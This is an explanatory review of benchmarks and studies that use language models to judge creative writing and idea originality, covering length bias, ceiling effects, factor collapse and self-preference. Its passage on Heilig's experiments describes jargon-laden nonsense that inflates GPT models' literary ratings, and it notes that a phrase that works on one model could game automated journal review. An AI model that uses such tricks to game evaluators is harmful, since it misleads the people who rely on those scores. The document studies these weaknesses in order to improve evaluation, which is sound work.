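The nine criteria include character, coherence, atmosphere and following the prompt. Only one mentions originality ("interesting and original"), and another rewards avoiding clichés. The score therefore mostly measures writing quality. Schapiro and colleagues found that the score correlates at .77 with MMLU-Pro, the general exam they used to measure capability.

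The benchmark has several controls for the judge's biases. It cuts stories off at 4,000 characters to limit the effect of length, so longer stories lose their endings. Schapiro and colleagues say the benchmark also reduces the effect of the order in which the judge reads the stories. Two of the nine criteria penalise showy vocabulary and excessive metaphor. The project doesn't correct for a judge's preference for its own writing, and warns that this may affect the scores. Since the judge is a version of Anthropic's Claude, the scores given to Claude models are the most open to doubt.

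The project also changed its judge from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4, according to Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *Spoiler Alert*. They examined the project's files and found that it had redone the rubric scores but not most of the Elo ratings, so two models' Elo ratings might come from different judges.

EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* describes Judgemark, a test meant to measure how good judge models are. Each judge scores the writing of 19 models on 36 narrow criteria. Judgemark's measures include how much the judge's scores vary and how well they correlate with the models' Chatbot Arena ratings and their results on EQ-Bench's test of emotional intelligence. These measures can expose a judge that gives every story the same grade, but they are weaker evidence that a judge recognises good fiction, because it could match the Arena ratings by rewarding whatever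 capable models have in common.

### Professional stories and predictable endings

Sui and colleagues gave EQ-Bench's rubric a harder test by using it to score literary short stories from the *New Yorker*. The rubric has 22 criteria and a scale from 0 to 100.

| Source of the stories | Rubric score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 83.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.0 |
| *New Yorker* | 78.6 |
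| Tell Me a Story (selected amateur work) | 60.9 |
| StoryStar (unselected amateur work) | 45.8 |

The judge ranked the three human sources in a sensible order, but put all three models above the professionals. Sui and colleagues consider it implausible that a model writing in a single pass surpassed authors who revise for months. One weakness of the comparison is that the criteria include following instructions, and the *New Yorker*'s authors were not writing for EQ-Bench's prompts. That could account for a gap of a few points, but is less likely to explain why the models scored as high as the magazine.

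Their own explanation is that the rubric omits narrative tension. To measure it, they stop a story after each sentence and have a language model write 100 possible endings. A second model checks which endings match what really happens. The score at that point is the share that don't match. The *New Yorker* stories averaged .77, and stories by EQ-Bench's top ten models averaged .63. The gap widened in the last fifth of the story, where the *New Yorker* stories averaged .61 and the models' stories .22, so the models' endings had become easy to guess.

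This measure reverses the rubric's ranking, but an unpredictable ending may also be a bad one. Five expert readers rated the tension in six generated stories, and their ratings correlated with the measure at .66. With six stories, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

### Lech Mazur's story benchmark

Lech Mazur's benchmark makes stories comparable by requiring every model to use the same elements. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* describes the original version, in which a model wrote 500 stories of roughly 400 to 500 words. Each story had to include ten randomly assigned elements: a character, an object, a concept, an attribute, an action, a method, a setting, a timeframe, a motivation and a tone. Seven judge models answered 16 questions about each story, and the model's score was its average on a scale from 0 to 10.

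Using seven judges makes the score less dependent on one model's preferences, although it doesn't remove preferences that all seven share. The score also depends on the questions, which covered six general qualities, including plot, character and originality, and how well the story used each of the ten elements. If every question had equal weight, originality was one sixteenth of the score, and a model could do well largely by including all ten elements. The benchmark nevertheless tracks general capability less closely than EQ-Bench does; its correlation with MMLU-Pro is .47 in Schapiro and colleagues' data.

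Mazur has since replaced the 0–10 scores with pairwise comparisons. The software combines them with a Thurstone model, which is similar to Elo but assumes that the quality of each model's stories follows a bell curve. The average rating is zero, so a model's rating can change when other models enter or leave the comparison, even if its own stories stay the same. For this reason, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, stopped updating its copy of the results. Its frozen copy covers 50 models as of August 2025, and those scores can't be compared with the newer ratings.

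### The Torrance Test of Creative Writing

The Torrance Test of Creative Writing, which Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues introduced in *Art or Artifice?* (2023), is the closest link between story grading and the older psychological tests. It consists of 14 yes-or-no questions grouped under Torrance's four headings of fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. The headings mean something different than they did in Torrance's original tests. For example, a single story has no list of answers to count, so the fluency questions cover craft, such as pacing. The test also grades a finished story, whereas Torrance's tests were meant to reveal a person's potential.

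The researchers had experienced creative writers judge 48 stories by answering 14 questions about each, with every question testing a narrow aspect of creativity. The 12 stories by professional authors passed 84.7% of the tests on average. Stories by ChatGPT passed 9%, and those by Claude, the best of the models, passed 30%. The models date from 2023, so these percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Language models from the same period also answered the questions, but even with creativity divided into these narrower questions, no model's answers correlated positively with the experts'.

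### Training judges on readers' votes

A judge can also learn from readers' choices instead of following a rubric. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in reply to a prompt and readers upvote the ones they like. It pairs stories written for the same prompt and treats the one with more upvotes as better. It has 43,827 pairs for training judges and 2,480 for testing them.

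Upvotes depend on more than quality, so Fein and colleagues filtered the pairs. They dropped stories with fewer than ten upvotes and pairs whose totals differed by less than 25%. They kept a pair only if the winner appeared later, since an older story has had more time to collect votes. They also balanced the pairs so that the longer story won no more often than the shorter one. The filtering mattered more than the amount of data. A small judge trained on over a million pairs matched only by time and votes levelled off at about 70% test accuracy, below the same judge trained on the filtered set.

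Their most accurate judge gives each story a score r. Training adjusts the judge to reduce

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Suppose the judge gives a 2 to the story readers preferred and a 1 to the other. The formula converts this difference into a 73% chance that the preferred story wins, and the loss is 0.31. If the judge reverses the scores, the chance falls to 27% and the loss rises to 1.31, so training changes the judge more.

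Fein and colleagues trained a judge based on Meta's Llama 8B to score stories. It picked the story with more upvotes in 78% of test pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best among the models they only prompted, at 73%. Small open models got between 56% and 60%. They also trained judges to answer just "A" or "B", which worked about as well as scoring. Training these judges to write out their reasoning first lowered accuracy to 72%.

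A good judge disagrees with the crowd in at least one pair in five, even when the votes differ clearly. Some of those disagreements may be the crowd's fault, because votes are noisy. Votes also reflect what Reddit users enjoy. The researchers read 50 pairs and found that the winners often had an unexpected twist, a clever punchline or wordplay. These are creative qualities, but a quiet, original story could lose to a good joke.

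People wrote all the stories in the pairs. To see whether the judge also worked on machine stories, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked 46 crowd workers to compare the story the judge ranked highest with the one it ranked lowest. They report that the workers' preferences were consistent with the judge's rankings. This is encouraging, but telling the best of 64 stories from the worst is much easier than ranking two good ones.

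### A judge that gave nearly everything full marks

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) tested whether a prompted judge treats human and machine stories alike. The study used 100 human stories from the same Reddit forum and 100 machine stories written for a separate set of 100 prompts. Five models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2) wrote 20 stories each. In all, 115 people gave 441 evaluations without knowing where the stories came from. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, was also given only the text.

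People and the judge rated every story from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions. The table shows the averages for six of them.

| Dimension | People: human stories | People: machine stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: machine stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
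| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

People's ratings of the two sets of stories differed significantly only on authenticity and elaboration, both in favour of the machines. The judge model scored the machine stories significantly higher on all 11 dimensions and gave every machine story full marks for creativity.

Tutone and colleagues describe this as a strong bias towards machine stories. The creativity scores alone are weak evidence for it, because the gap between the two sets was 0.10 points in the judge's scores and 0.11 in people's. Only the judge's gap was statistically significant, because its scores hardly varied while people's varied a lot. The scale's ceiling of 5 may also have hidden a larger preference by the judge for machine stories. The novelty scores are better evidence, since the judge favoured the machine stories by 0.70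 points and people favoured them by only 0.15. On surprise, people slightly preferred the human stories and the judge preferred the machine ones.

The researchers then tested whether the judge could at least rank the human stories as people did. They used Kendall's tau, which compares the order that two sets of scores give to every pair of stories. Tau is 1 if the orders always match, 0 if matches and mismatches are equally common, and −1 if the orders are always opposite. It was .31 for elaboration (the highest of the 11), .23 for creativity and .01 for surprise, where the judge did no better than chance. Without ties, a tau of .23 would mean that people and the judge put about 62% of pairs in the same order.

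The ceiling affects these figures too. An average of 4.90 over 100 stories puts the total only ten points below the maximum, so at most ten stories can have lost a full point, and the correlation for creativity depends on those few. For the machine stories, the correlation is undefined because all the scores are identical. The judge failed to distinguish between these stories, which is a serious fault in a grader but not the same as ranking them wrongly.

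The human ratings were also noisy. Each story had an average of 2.2 ratings, and different readers might have ranked the stories differently. Even a perfect judge would not correlate highly with averages of so few ratings. Translation may have added to the noise. Of the 115 people, 105 were native Italian speakers who could read the stories in Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, while each model translated its own. Anyone who chose Italian therefore read the human stories in a model's wording, which could have made the two sets seem more alike than they were.

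Tutone and colleagues also found that people's creativity ratings correlated most strongly with novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity. The judge's creativity ratings correlated most strongly with elaboration, and not at all with surprise or usefulness. The judge may rate stories as more creative when they are more detailed, but its creativity and elaboration scores were so close to 5 that a few weak stories could have produced much of the pattern.

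Simpler software could not replace the judge model. The Creativity Index, which measures how much of a text does not match phrases of five to twelve words found on the web, had a correlation of .07 with people's creativity ratings. Across the seven automatic measures the researchers tried, the strongest positive correlation was .29, between repetitive sentence structures and elaboration.

The study is good evidence against asking Llama 3.3 for a score from 1 to 5, but weaker evidence against judge models in general. The researchers chose this older open model partly so that others could repeat the work, and they acknowledge that commercial models often agree slightly better with people. Llama 3.3 wrote none of the stories, so it was not favouring its own output, though it may have favoured writing like its own. A stronger judge, or one that compared stories in pairs, might have avoided the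 ceiling.

### Which readers a judge should match

The studies disagree partly because they used different readers. Fein and colleagues used Reddit users' votes, Tutone and colleagues used a mix of academics, students and people outside universities, and Chakrabarty and colleagues used experienced writers. The experienced writers found professional stories far better than machine ones, while Tutone and colleagues' readers found hobbyists' stories about as good as machine ones. This contrast can't all be attributed to the readers' expertise, because the human authors also differed and the machine stories came from models about two years apart.

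Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of AI, argues that voters on crowdsourced leaderboards decide in seconds and reward prose that makes a strong first impression. As an example of an error these voters could miss, it describes a character who sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair. The company has a commercial reason to recommend its expert writers, but the point is sensible, since a reader has to remember the booth to notice the mistake.

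Another way to use experts is to keep only the judgements they agree on. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) describes a dataset that Ying and colleagues built in 2025 from pairs of stories and other writing by more than 20 models. Eleven professional evaluators trained for eight hours and then scored each text from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional resonance. Ying and colleagues kept a pair only if at least two of three evaluators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point. This gives the judge model a clearer target than Reddit votes do, but it leaves out the pairs that experts disagree on.

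A judge model that agrees with a crowd's combined ranking may not agree with any individual voter. *SlopBench* (2026) cites an analysis by Garbacea and colleagues, who fitted a separate Bradley–Terry ranking to each of 115 arena voters. On average, a voter's ranking correlated at only .04 with the combined ranking of all voters. The average was .43 with Elo ratings, so the near-zero result is probably due largely to how Bradley–Terry handles a small number of votes, though even a correlation of .43 leaves plenty of room for personal taste.

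Judges tend to look more accurate when researchers compare whole models instead of single stories. Suppose one model's stories are always slightly better than another's, and a judge picks the better story only 62% of the time. Over 280 independent comparisons, the better model will almost certainly win more than half. GPT-5.2's verdicts fit this pattern. It preferred the best of Motwani and colleagues' trained models to the original in 73.9% of comparisons, and people did so in 70.5%. But averaging cancels only random mistakes. If the judge favors elaborate stories, more comparisons will make its results more precise without correcting that bias.

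*Creativity Benchmark* found mixed results for marketing ideas. It had three judges rank models using EQ-Bench's instructions and compared their rankings with those from human raters. For deliberately wild ideas, the correlation was .63 with Claude 4 Sonnet as the judge and .30 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. For ordinary ideas, Claude's correlation fell to .24, and GPT-4o had the highest at .35. Only the judge or the task had changed, so a good result for one judge on one kind of writing doesn't guarantee a good result for another judge or another kind of writing.

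### When many criteria become one

If a judge gives every well-written story high marks on all 22 criteria in a rubric, the scores together provide only as much information as one score. Psychometricians call this factor collapse, because a single underlying factor accounts for nearly all the scores.

The effect is easy to calculate when every pair of criteria has the same correlation r. With k criteria, the share of the total variation that one factor can account for is

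(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k.

With five criteria and a correlation of .3, the share is 44%, and the other 56% reflects differences between the criteria. With a correlation of .93, the share is 94%, so a story's originality score adds almost no information beyond its prose score.

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark in which a judge model compares chatbots' answers to difficult user requests. The judges' scores on different criteria were nearly interchangeable, with correlations above .93 for most criteria. When DeepSeek-R1-32B was the judge, these scores explained less than 10% of the variation in its overall verdicts. The benchmark covers much more than fiction, so the figures may be different for stories.

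A researcher who checked only the rubric's reliability could mistake factor collapse for a strength. If five criteria correlate at .93, Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of whether a test's items agree, would be about .99.

Tutone and colleagues had a similar problem in their first trials, when they asked Llama for all 11 scores at once. The scores were highly correlated, and the judge didn't separate polished but derivative stories from rough but inventive ones. They therefore asked for each score in a new session that contained only one definition. This prevents one score from influencing the next, but polished prose can still influence all 11.

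Some correlation between criteria is real, because a talented writer tends to be good at several things. People's creativity ratings in the same study were related to all ten other dimensions. A researcher could test whether a judge can tell the criteria apart by replacing a well-written story's plot with a familiar one while keeping the prose equally good. If it can, the originality score should drop much more than the prose score.

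## Longer answers and higher scores

A chatbot often answers the AUT with a short product description where a person gives two or three words. *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) quotes an example from a 2025 study by Arora, Thabane and colleagues. Asked for uses for a shoe, a model suggested a portable Zen garden and explained that you fill the shoe with fine sand and add pebbles and a toothpick rake for "instant relaxation". The answer has 29 words, though "portable Zen garden" is enough to state the idea. A scorer that rates the full answer as more original than those three words may be rewarding the description instead of the idea. Researchers call this tendency to overrate long, detailed answers elaboration bias.

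Stories have the same problem, because a longer story gives a judge model more plot and description to reward. In Tutone and colleagues' study, for example, the judge's creativity scores correlated more strongly with its elaboration scores than with any others.

Even a small bonus per word can add up. Suppose a scorer adds 0.05 points for every extra word, whatever the idea. If a model's answers average 16 words and people's average 6, the model will lead by 0.5 points even if both have the same ideas.

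### When length lowers a score

Human raters tend to prefer longer answers. However, Patel, MacPherson and Hoffman (2025) note in *Investigating age-related differences in semantic control mechanisms involved in creative cognition* that longer answers tend to score lower on semantic distance when the software uses latent semantic analysis, an early kind of word embedding.

One likely reason for the lower distances is the way software combines words. Suppose it adds up the embeddings of an answer's n words and compares the total with the embedding of "brick". If all the embeddings have the same length, and every word has a cosine similarity of c to "brick" and to each of the other words, then

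distance = 1 − c√n / √(1 + (n − 1)c).

With c at .2, a one-word answer has a distance of .80, a three-word answer .71 and a ten-word answer .62, even though no word in the longer answers is closer to "brick". Adding the embeddings strengthens what the words have in common, including their slight similarity to "brick", and partly cancels their differences. Scoring an answer by its most distant word has the opposite effect, because an extra word can raise the score but never lower it. Hubert and colleagues found that GPT-4's answers were both more elaborate and more distant than people's, but whether the extra detail raised GPT-4's distance scores depends on the rule their software used.

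Patel and colleagues also measured the effect of length on newer scores. They gave 120 younger and older adults two minutes each to think aloud while coming up with uses for a hanger and a bucket, and the answers averaged about ten words. People who gave longer answers got higher scores from both human raters and Ocsai, even after the researchers controlled for age, reasoning and other abilities. Human ratings were 0.05 points higher for each standard deviation of added length, or three to four words. That difference is substantial, even on a five-point scale, because people's average ratings had a standard deviation of only about 0.12.

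Length did not significantly predict how rare people's ideas were. Rarity scoring groups differently worded versions of the same idea, so this result suggests that raters responded partly to wording. The evidence is not strong, because the estimated effect on rarity was also positive and a larger study might have detected it. Still, if human raters favour longer answers, scorers such as Ocsai and CLAUS could have learnt to do the same from the ratings used to train them.

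### GPT-4o and 81 students

Domanti and colleagues compared human and automatic ratings of the same answers. They used data from 81 Italian psychology students, who had three minutes per object to name aloud as many original uses as they could for a shoe and a fork. An experimenter transcribed the recordings. GPT-4o got the same instructions in 81 separate chats and gave 3,548 of the 4,813 valid answers, an average of 43.8 per chat compared with 15.6 per student.

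Two trained people rated every answer from 1 to 5 based on how uncommon, remote and clever the idea was, without knowing who or what had produced it. The researchers later scored the same answers with Ocsai 1.6, CLAUS and GPT-4o itself, which received the human raters' instructions. They then used each rater's own scores to split the students into a more original half and a less original half.

To test whether detail affected the automatic scores, the researchers cut every answer down to its core idea, such as "portable Zen garden", and scored it again. They also made small changes to some of the students' answers, such as shortening "as small bag" to "small bag". The table shows the average scores, with CLAUS's and GPT-4o's converted to the five-point scale.

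| Rater | Text rated | GPT-4o's answers | Less original students | More original students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Full answer | 1.99 | 1.96 | 2.11 |
| Ocsai | Full answer | 2.87 | 2.62 | 2.70 |
| Ocsai | Core idea | 2.77 | 2.46 | 2.80 |
| CLAUS | Full answer | 3.31 | 2.96 | 3.09 |
| CLAUS | Core idea | 3.02 | 2.95 | 3.10 |
| GPT-4o | Full answer | 3.49 | 2.37 | 3.07 |
| GPT-4o | Core idea | 2.06 | 2.04 | 2.78 |

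People rated the more original students above GPT-4o, while all three automatic raters put GPT-4o first. When given only the core ideas, the automatic raters also put the more original students first, although Ocsai's difference was not quite statistically significant (p = .051). The change was largest when GPT-4o rated its own ideas. Their average score fell by 1.43 points, to the same level as the less original students' ideas.

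Domanti and colleagues describe the first result as a self-preference bias that disappeared once they controlled for elaboration. Detail clearly mattered, but cutting an answer to its core also removes its style. GPT-4o might have given lower scores because the answers were shorter, because they no longer resembled its own writing, or because some of the ideas were less clever without their details.

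### What the human ratings can support

The human raters made few distinctions between answers, giving 94% of them exactly 2 out of 5. The students scored only 0.12 points higher than GPT-4o for originality. Just 13 of the students' 1,265 answers (about 1%) scored 4 or more, compared with 6 of GPT-4o's 3,548 (about 0.2%), so the students were roughly six times as likely to produce an answer the raters found highly original. But only 19 answers scored that high, so this ratio could change considerably if the raters had scored a few answers differently.

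The two raters agreed closely, with a reliability of .93. This shows they applied the scale in the same way, but not that GPT-4o's answers were all equally unoriginal. Raters who used more of the scale might have found larger differences between GPT-4o and the students, or ranked the two differently.

Ocsai's scores correlated with the human ratings at .59 for the students' answers alone, but at .28 once the researchers added GPT-4o's answers. The narrow spread of human ratings may have weakened both correlations. The drop is still some evidence that a scorer fitted to people's answers works less well when machine answers are included.

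People also never rated the core ideas on their own. If people prefer longer answers, as Patel and colleagues' results suggest, GPT-4o's descriptions may have raised its human ratings too. The more original students might then have had a larger lead if people had rated only the core ideas.

The division of the students makes the reversal look more complete than it was. Each rater's more original half had to beat its less original half, because that rater's scores had determined who was in which half. The researchers then compared the top half of the students with all of GPT-4o's chats. Averaging the two halves gives a rough comparison with the students as a whole:

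- On Ocsai, GPT-4o's lead shrinks from about 0.21 points for full answers to 0.14 for core ideas.
- On CLAUS, its lead of about 0.29 points disappears.
- With GPT-4o as the rater, a lead of 0.77 points becomes a deficit of 0.35.

If the two halves gave similar numbers of answers, these figures suggest that detail explains all of GPT-4o's lead on two of the automatic raters, but only about a third of it on Ocsai.

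### Two earlier studies

Min Tang and colleagues found a similar disagreement between people and Ocsai in 2025. According to PsyPost's *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds*, they assigned 202 university students in Germany to work with another student, Google or ChatGPT. The tasks included finding uses for a fork and for trousers, and imagining a world without food. Human judges rated the ideas from pairs of students as more original than those from students who used ChatGPT. Ocsai gave higher scores to the ChatGPT group's answers, which tended to be longer.

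Tang and colleagues then controlled for the number of characters. PsyPost says that the ChatGPT group's advantage "disappeared", while Domanti and colleagues say that it was "significantly reduced". Both could be true if a small advantage remained but was no longer statistically significant.

Arora and colleagues, whose study included the Zen garden answer, scored only the core ideas in the models' answers. Domanti and colleagues report that Ocsai still rated ideas from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 as more original than people's ideas.

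Domanti and colleagues contrast Arora and colleagues' finding with that of Tang and colleagues. Arora and colleagues' finding also seems to conflict with Domanti and colleagues' own result, in which the more original students came out ahead on core ideas. This may be mostly because Arora and colleagues compared the models with the average person, while Domanti and colleagues' result compares them with the top half of the students. When all the students are treated as one group, Ocsai still scores GPT-4o's core ideas higher than theirs. Tang and colleagues' result is harder to compare with either, because their participants worked with ChatGPT and the researchers adjusted the scores for length instead of shortening the answers.

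### Detail as part of the idea

Removing all the detail can also make a score less accurate. One of the more original students in Domanti and colleagues' study suggested using a fork as a bridge for ants in an anthill. Shortened to "bridge", the answer would be much duller. In the Zen garden answer, the promise of relaxation is closer to advertising, but the toothpick rake is arguably a second clever idea.

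Patel and colleagues' data give some support to this objection. Their analysis grouped creativity measures that rise and fall together, and elaboration fell into the same group as rarity, human ratings and Ocsai's scores. People with more original ideas may need more words to explain them. But the raters' preference for longer answers would also contribute to this grouping, so the result can't show how much of the detail was creative.

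*The Roles of Idea Generation and Elaboration in Human-AI Collaborative Creativity* offers indirect evidence against a link between length and originality. In the study, 263 university students wrote short stories with and without ChatGPT. The stories written with its help were more original, and the gain was associated with asking ChatGPT for new concepts, characters or plot elements. Asking it to refine or evaluate existing ideas did not predict a gain. The evidence is indirect because refining a story can also mean cutting it.

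Controlling for length too strongly can bias scores against longer answers. In the earlier example, each extra word added 0.05 points to the score. Suppose 0.02 of those points reflect details that make the idea more original, and the other 0.03 are bias. Ten extra words should then add 0.2 points, but they add 0.5. A researcher who subtracts the full 0.5 replaces an error of 0.3 in favour of the longer answer with an error of 0.2 against it.

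### Truncation, matching and regression

The simplest way to control for length is to truncate longer texts. EQ-Bench's limit of 4,000 characters cuts off the endings of long stories, and it doesn't correct for the difference in length between a 2,000-character story and a 4,000-character one.

Another option is to compare texts of similar length. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) developed this approach for AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 general requests to chatbots. A GPT-4 judge compares each answer with a reference answer, also written by GPT-4. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins.

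They first asked why longer answers win. They proposed that the judge's preference depends on an answer's desirability (qualities such as correctness and consistency) and its information mass, the amount of information it contains, which usually grows with length. In one test, they copied each of GPT-4's answers three times, which added length but no information. The longer versions won less than half of their comparisons with the originals. Answers full of unrelated detail also did badly. But when they asked GPT-4 for comprehensive answers, it won more often than usual, and when they asked for brief ones, it won less often. The judge therefore seems to reward additional content rather than length itself.

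A prompt that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70.2%. The same prompt raised Llama 3 70B's win rate against GPT-4 from 34.3% to 56.5%. These gains can't be attributed to detail alone, since the prompt also asked for relevance and logic.

Hu and colleagues' length-matched version, AdapAlpaca, compares each answer with a reference answer in the same length range. In one example, GPT-4 and human judges compared two replies to a question about whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 preferred the reply of more than 500 words, while the people preferred the one of about 200. When the reference was also more than 500 words long, GPT-4 and the people agreed.

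The researchers also tested Tülu 2 models before and after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The training raised win rates on both benchmarks, but by more on AlpacaEval, so part of the apparent improvement there came from longer answers. One drawback of matching is that a padded answer is compared with a reference of the same length, so taking 500 words to say what could fit in 200 lowers its score little or not at all.

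Regression can adjust for length without new reference answers. In its simplest form, a researcher fits

score = a + b × words + d × machine,

where "machine" is 1 for a model's answer and 0 for a person's. The slope b is the effect of one extra word, and d is the difference that remains between a model's answer and a person's of the same length. In the invented example, b is 0.05 and d is zero. Yann Dubois and colleagues used a related method for AlpacaEval in 2024. They fitted a model to the judge's verdicts and removed the part related to length. According to Hu and colleagues, the adjusted win rates matched human preferences more closely than the original ones, and changed less when a model gave concise or wordy answers.

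Regression works best when the lengths overlap. If every human answer has 4 to 8 words and every machine answer has 14 to 18, there are no human and machine answers of the same length to compare. The result then depends on assuming that each extra word has the same effect at every length. This is a serious problem for the AUT, where people and chatbots often write answers of very different lengths.

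### Separating analysis from judging

*Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) hides the original text from the judge to try to make it less sensitive to wording. In the paper's system, CreaEval, one language model reads a response and takes notes on each criterion. A second model, the judge, then scores the response using only the notes, the task and a rubric. For example, if the notes describe a problem as "a minor issue", the judge can score it low for importance without seeing how impressively the writer presented it.

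The researchers mainly tested CreaEval on 200 responses to a six-step task in which the writer identifies problems in a future scenario, proposes solutions and develops one into an action plan. They measured agreement with human scores using quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. CreaEval averaged .64, compared with .47 for a model fine-tuned on human scores and .24 for judges that scored the responses directly. A version in which a single model did both the analysis and the judging reached .21, which suggests that separating the two was important.

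CreaEval also did better than direct scoring on simpler tasks. Its agreement with people was .74 on AUT originality, against .27 for direct scoring, and .71 on stories, against .36. The fine-tuned model reached .69 on the AUT, and CreaEval's lead over it was not statistically significant.

The effect on length bias was much smaller. Wang and colleagues found that the correlation between an action plan's length and its development score was 5.81% lower with CreaEval than with direct scoring. That is a relative change, so a correlation of .50 would fall only to about .47. Development is also an odd criterion for this test because it measures how detailed the plan is, and a longer plan should often score higher. Testing originality scores instead, and comparing the result with the correlation between length and human scores, would show more clearly whether CreaEval reduces bias.

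Some bias may also remain because the first model still reads the full response and may write more favourable notes on a long, polished one. All the judges then work from those notes and can repeat the same mistake. CreaEval also takes a median of about 43,000 tokens and 173 seconds per response, compared with 13,000 tokens and 30 seconds for direct scoring.

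## Style, authorship and what judge models prefer

Length is only one of the things that can sway a judge model. Suppose readers like a human story and a machine-written one equally well, but a judge model scores them differently. It could do so for several reasons:

- The judge rewards a surface feature, such as dense metaphor. A human author who used as much metaphor would get the same bonus.
- The judge prefers text that resembles its own writing. A judge from another developer might then reverse the verdict.
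- The judge reacts to a line in the prompt that names the author. Changing that line would change the score, even if the story stayed the same.

These effects are separate and can push the same story's score in opposite directions, though researchers often describe them all as bias for or against AI.

### Literary-sounding nonsense

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested how vocabulary affects the ratings that OpenAI's models give. He began with three plain sentences in which a man walks down a street, it rains and the man sees a surveillance camera. Step by step, he added film-noir atmosphere, technical jargon and references to the body, and asked the models to rate each version out of 10 for literary quality (*ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, AFP in The Star, March 2026).

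One of the most extreme versions, which begins "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash", is close to meaningless but got a high rating. Heilig repeated the tests many times and found the same preference in models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The preference persisted when he switched on reasoning, in which a model works through a question in writing before answering.

AFP's report gives no average scores, and the work had not yet been peer reviewed, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The plain version is also easy to beat, since three flat sentences deserve few points for literary quality and some added atmosphere could fairly raise the score. A high score is harder to justify once the sentences stop making sense, although a model might be treating the fragments as experimental poetry. Shuffling the words would help to test this. If the score hardly changed, the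 vocabulary alone would probably be responsible for the high score.

Heilig also found that adding nonsense to an argument, such as a few gloomy phrases about the void, could raise or lower GPT's evaluation of it. The poetry defence doesn't apply here, because such phrases don't make an argument stronger or weaker.

Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025. He later noticed that GPT's responses described some of his test phrases as a "literary experiment", which suggested to him that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognise them. The model could also have learnt this from articles about his work, but in either case a fair retest needs new phrases.

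Models older than GPT-5 had this weakness too. In *Large Language Models are Biased to Overestimate Profoundness* (2023), Herrera-Berg and colleagues asked GPT-4 and other models to rate how profound mundane, motivational and pseudo-profound statements were. Pseudo-profound statements string impressive words together without saying anything clear. The models' ratings correlated with people's across statements, but nearly all the models overrated the pseudo-profound ones. Including example ratings in the prompt brought the models' ratings closer to people's, but asking for step-by-step reasoning did not.

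Henry Shevlin, a researcher at the University of Cambridge who had no part in Heilig's work, told AFP that such phrases can short-circuit an AI's judgement, but that he wasn't sure people are so different. Research on people supports him up to a point. In a 2015 study by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, people rated computer-generated pseudo-profound sentences between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound on average. The models' ratings in 2023 were higher than people's, which suggests a difference of degree. Shevlin was more worried about processes with little human oversight, such as academic journals that use language models to review submissions. Human reviewers probably differ in which nonsense impresses them, but an author who found a phrase that worked on one model could use it on every journal relying on that model.

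### Text like the judge's own

A judge model that gives its own stories high scores may write well. Self-preference means scoring its own stories above human stories that people rate as equally good, so a study needs human ratings to detect it.

The evidence on whether models favour their own creative work is mixed. In one experiment, GPT-3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 both favoured their own short stories, and their ratings differed significantly from people's. Al Rabeyah and colleagues found no sign that four models favoured their own uses for objects. In Domanti and colleagues' AUT data, GPT-4o's preference for its own ideas disappeared when the researchers removed the extra detail.

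One possible cause of self-preference is that the judge recognises its own text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested this in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), using summaries of news articles. They fine-tuned models to be better or worse at recognising their own summaries, and the models that were better at it preferred their own summaries more strongly. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between models without this fine-tuning, because the researchers changed the ability themselves. But the fine-tuning could have changed other things too.

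Another possible cause is familiarity, which researchers measure by perplexity. Perplexity is how unpredictable a text is to a particular language model. If the model gives the N words of a text probabilities of p_1 to p_N, each based on the words before it, then

perplexity = (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

For example, if a model assigns probabilities of .5 and .125 to the words in a two-word phrase, their product is .0625 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had chosen each word from four equally likely options. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, because it was generated by drawing words to which the model assigned high probabilities.

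*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared models' verdicts on chatbot answers with people's. The models rated low-perplexity answers, meaning those they found more predictable, higher than people did, whether or not the models had written them. On this account, a judge overrates its own text because it finds that text predictable, and it doesn't need to recognize the text as its own.

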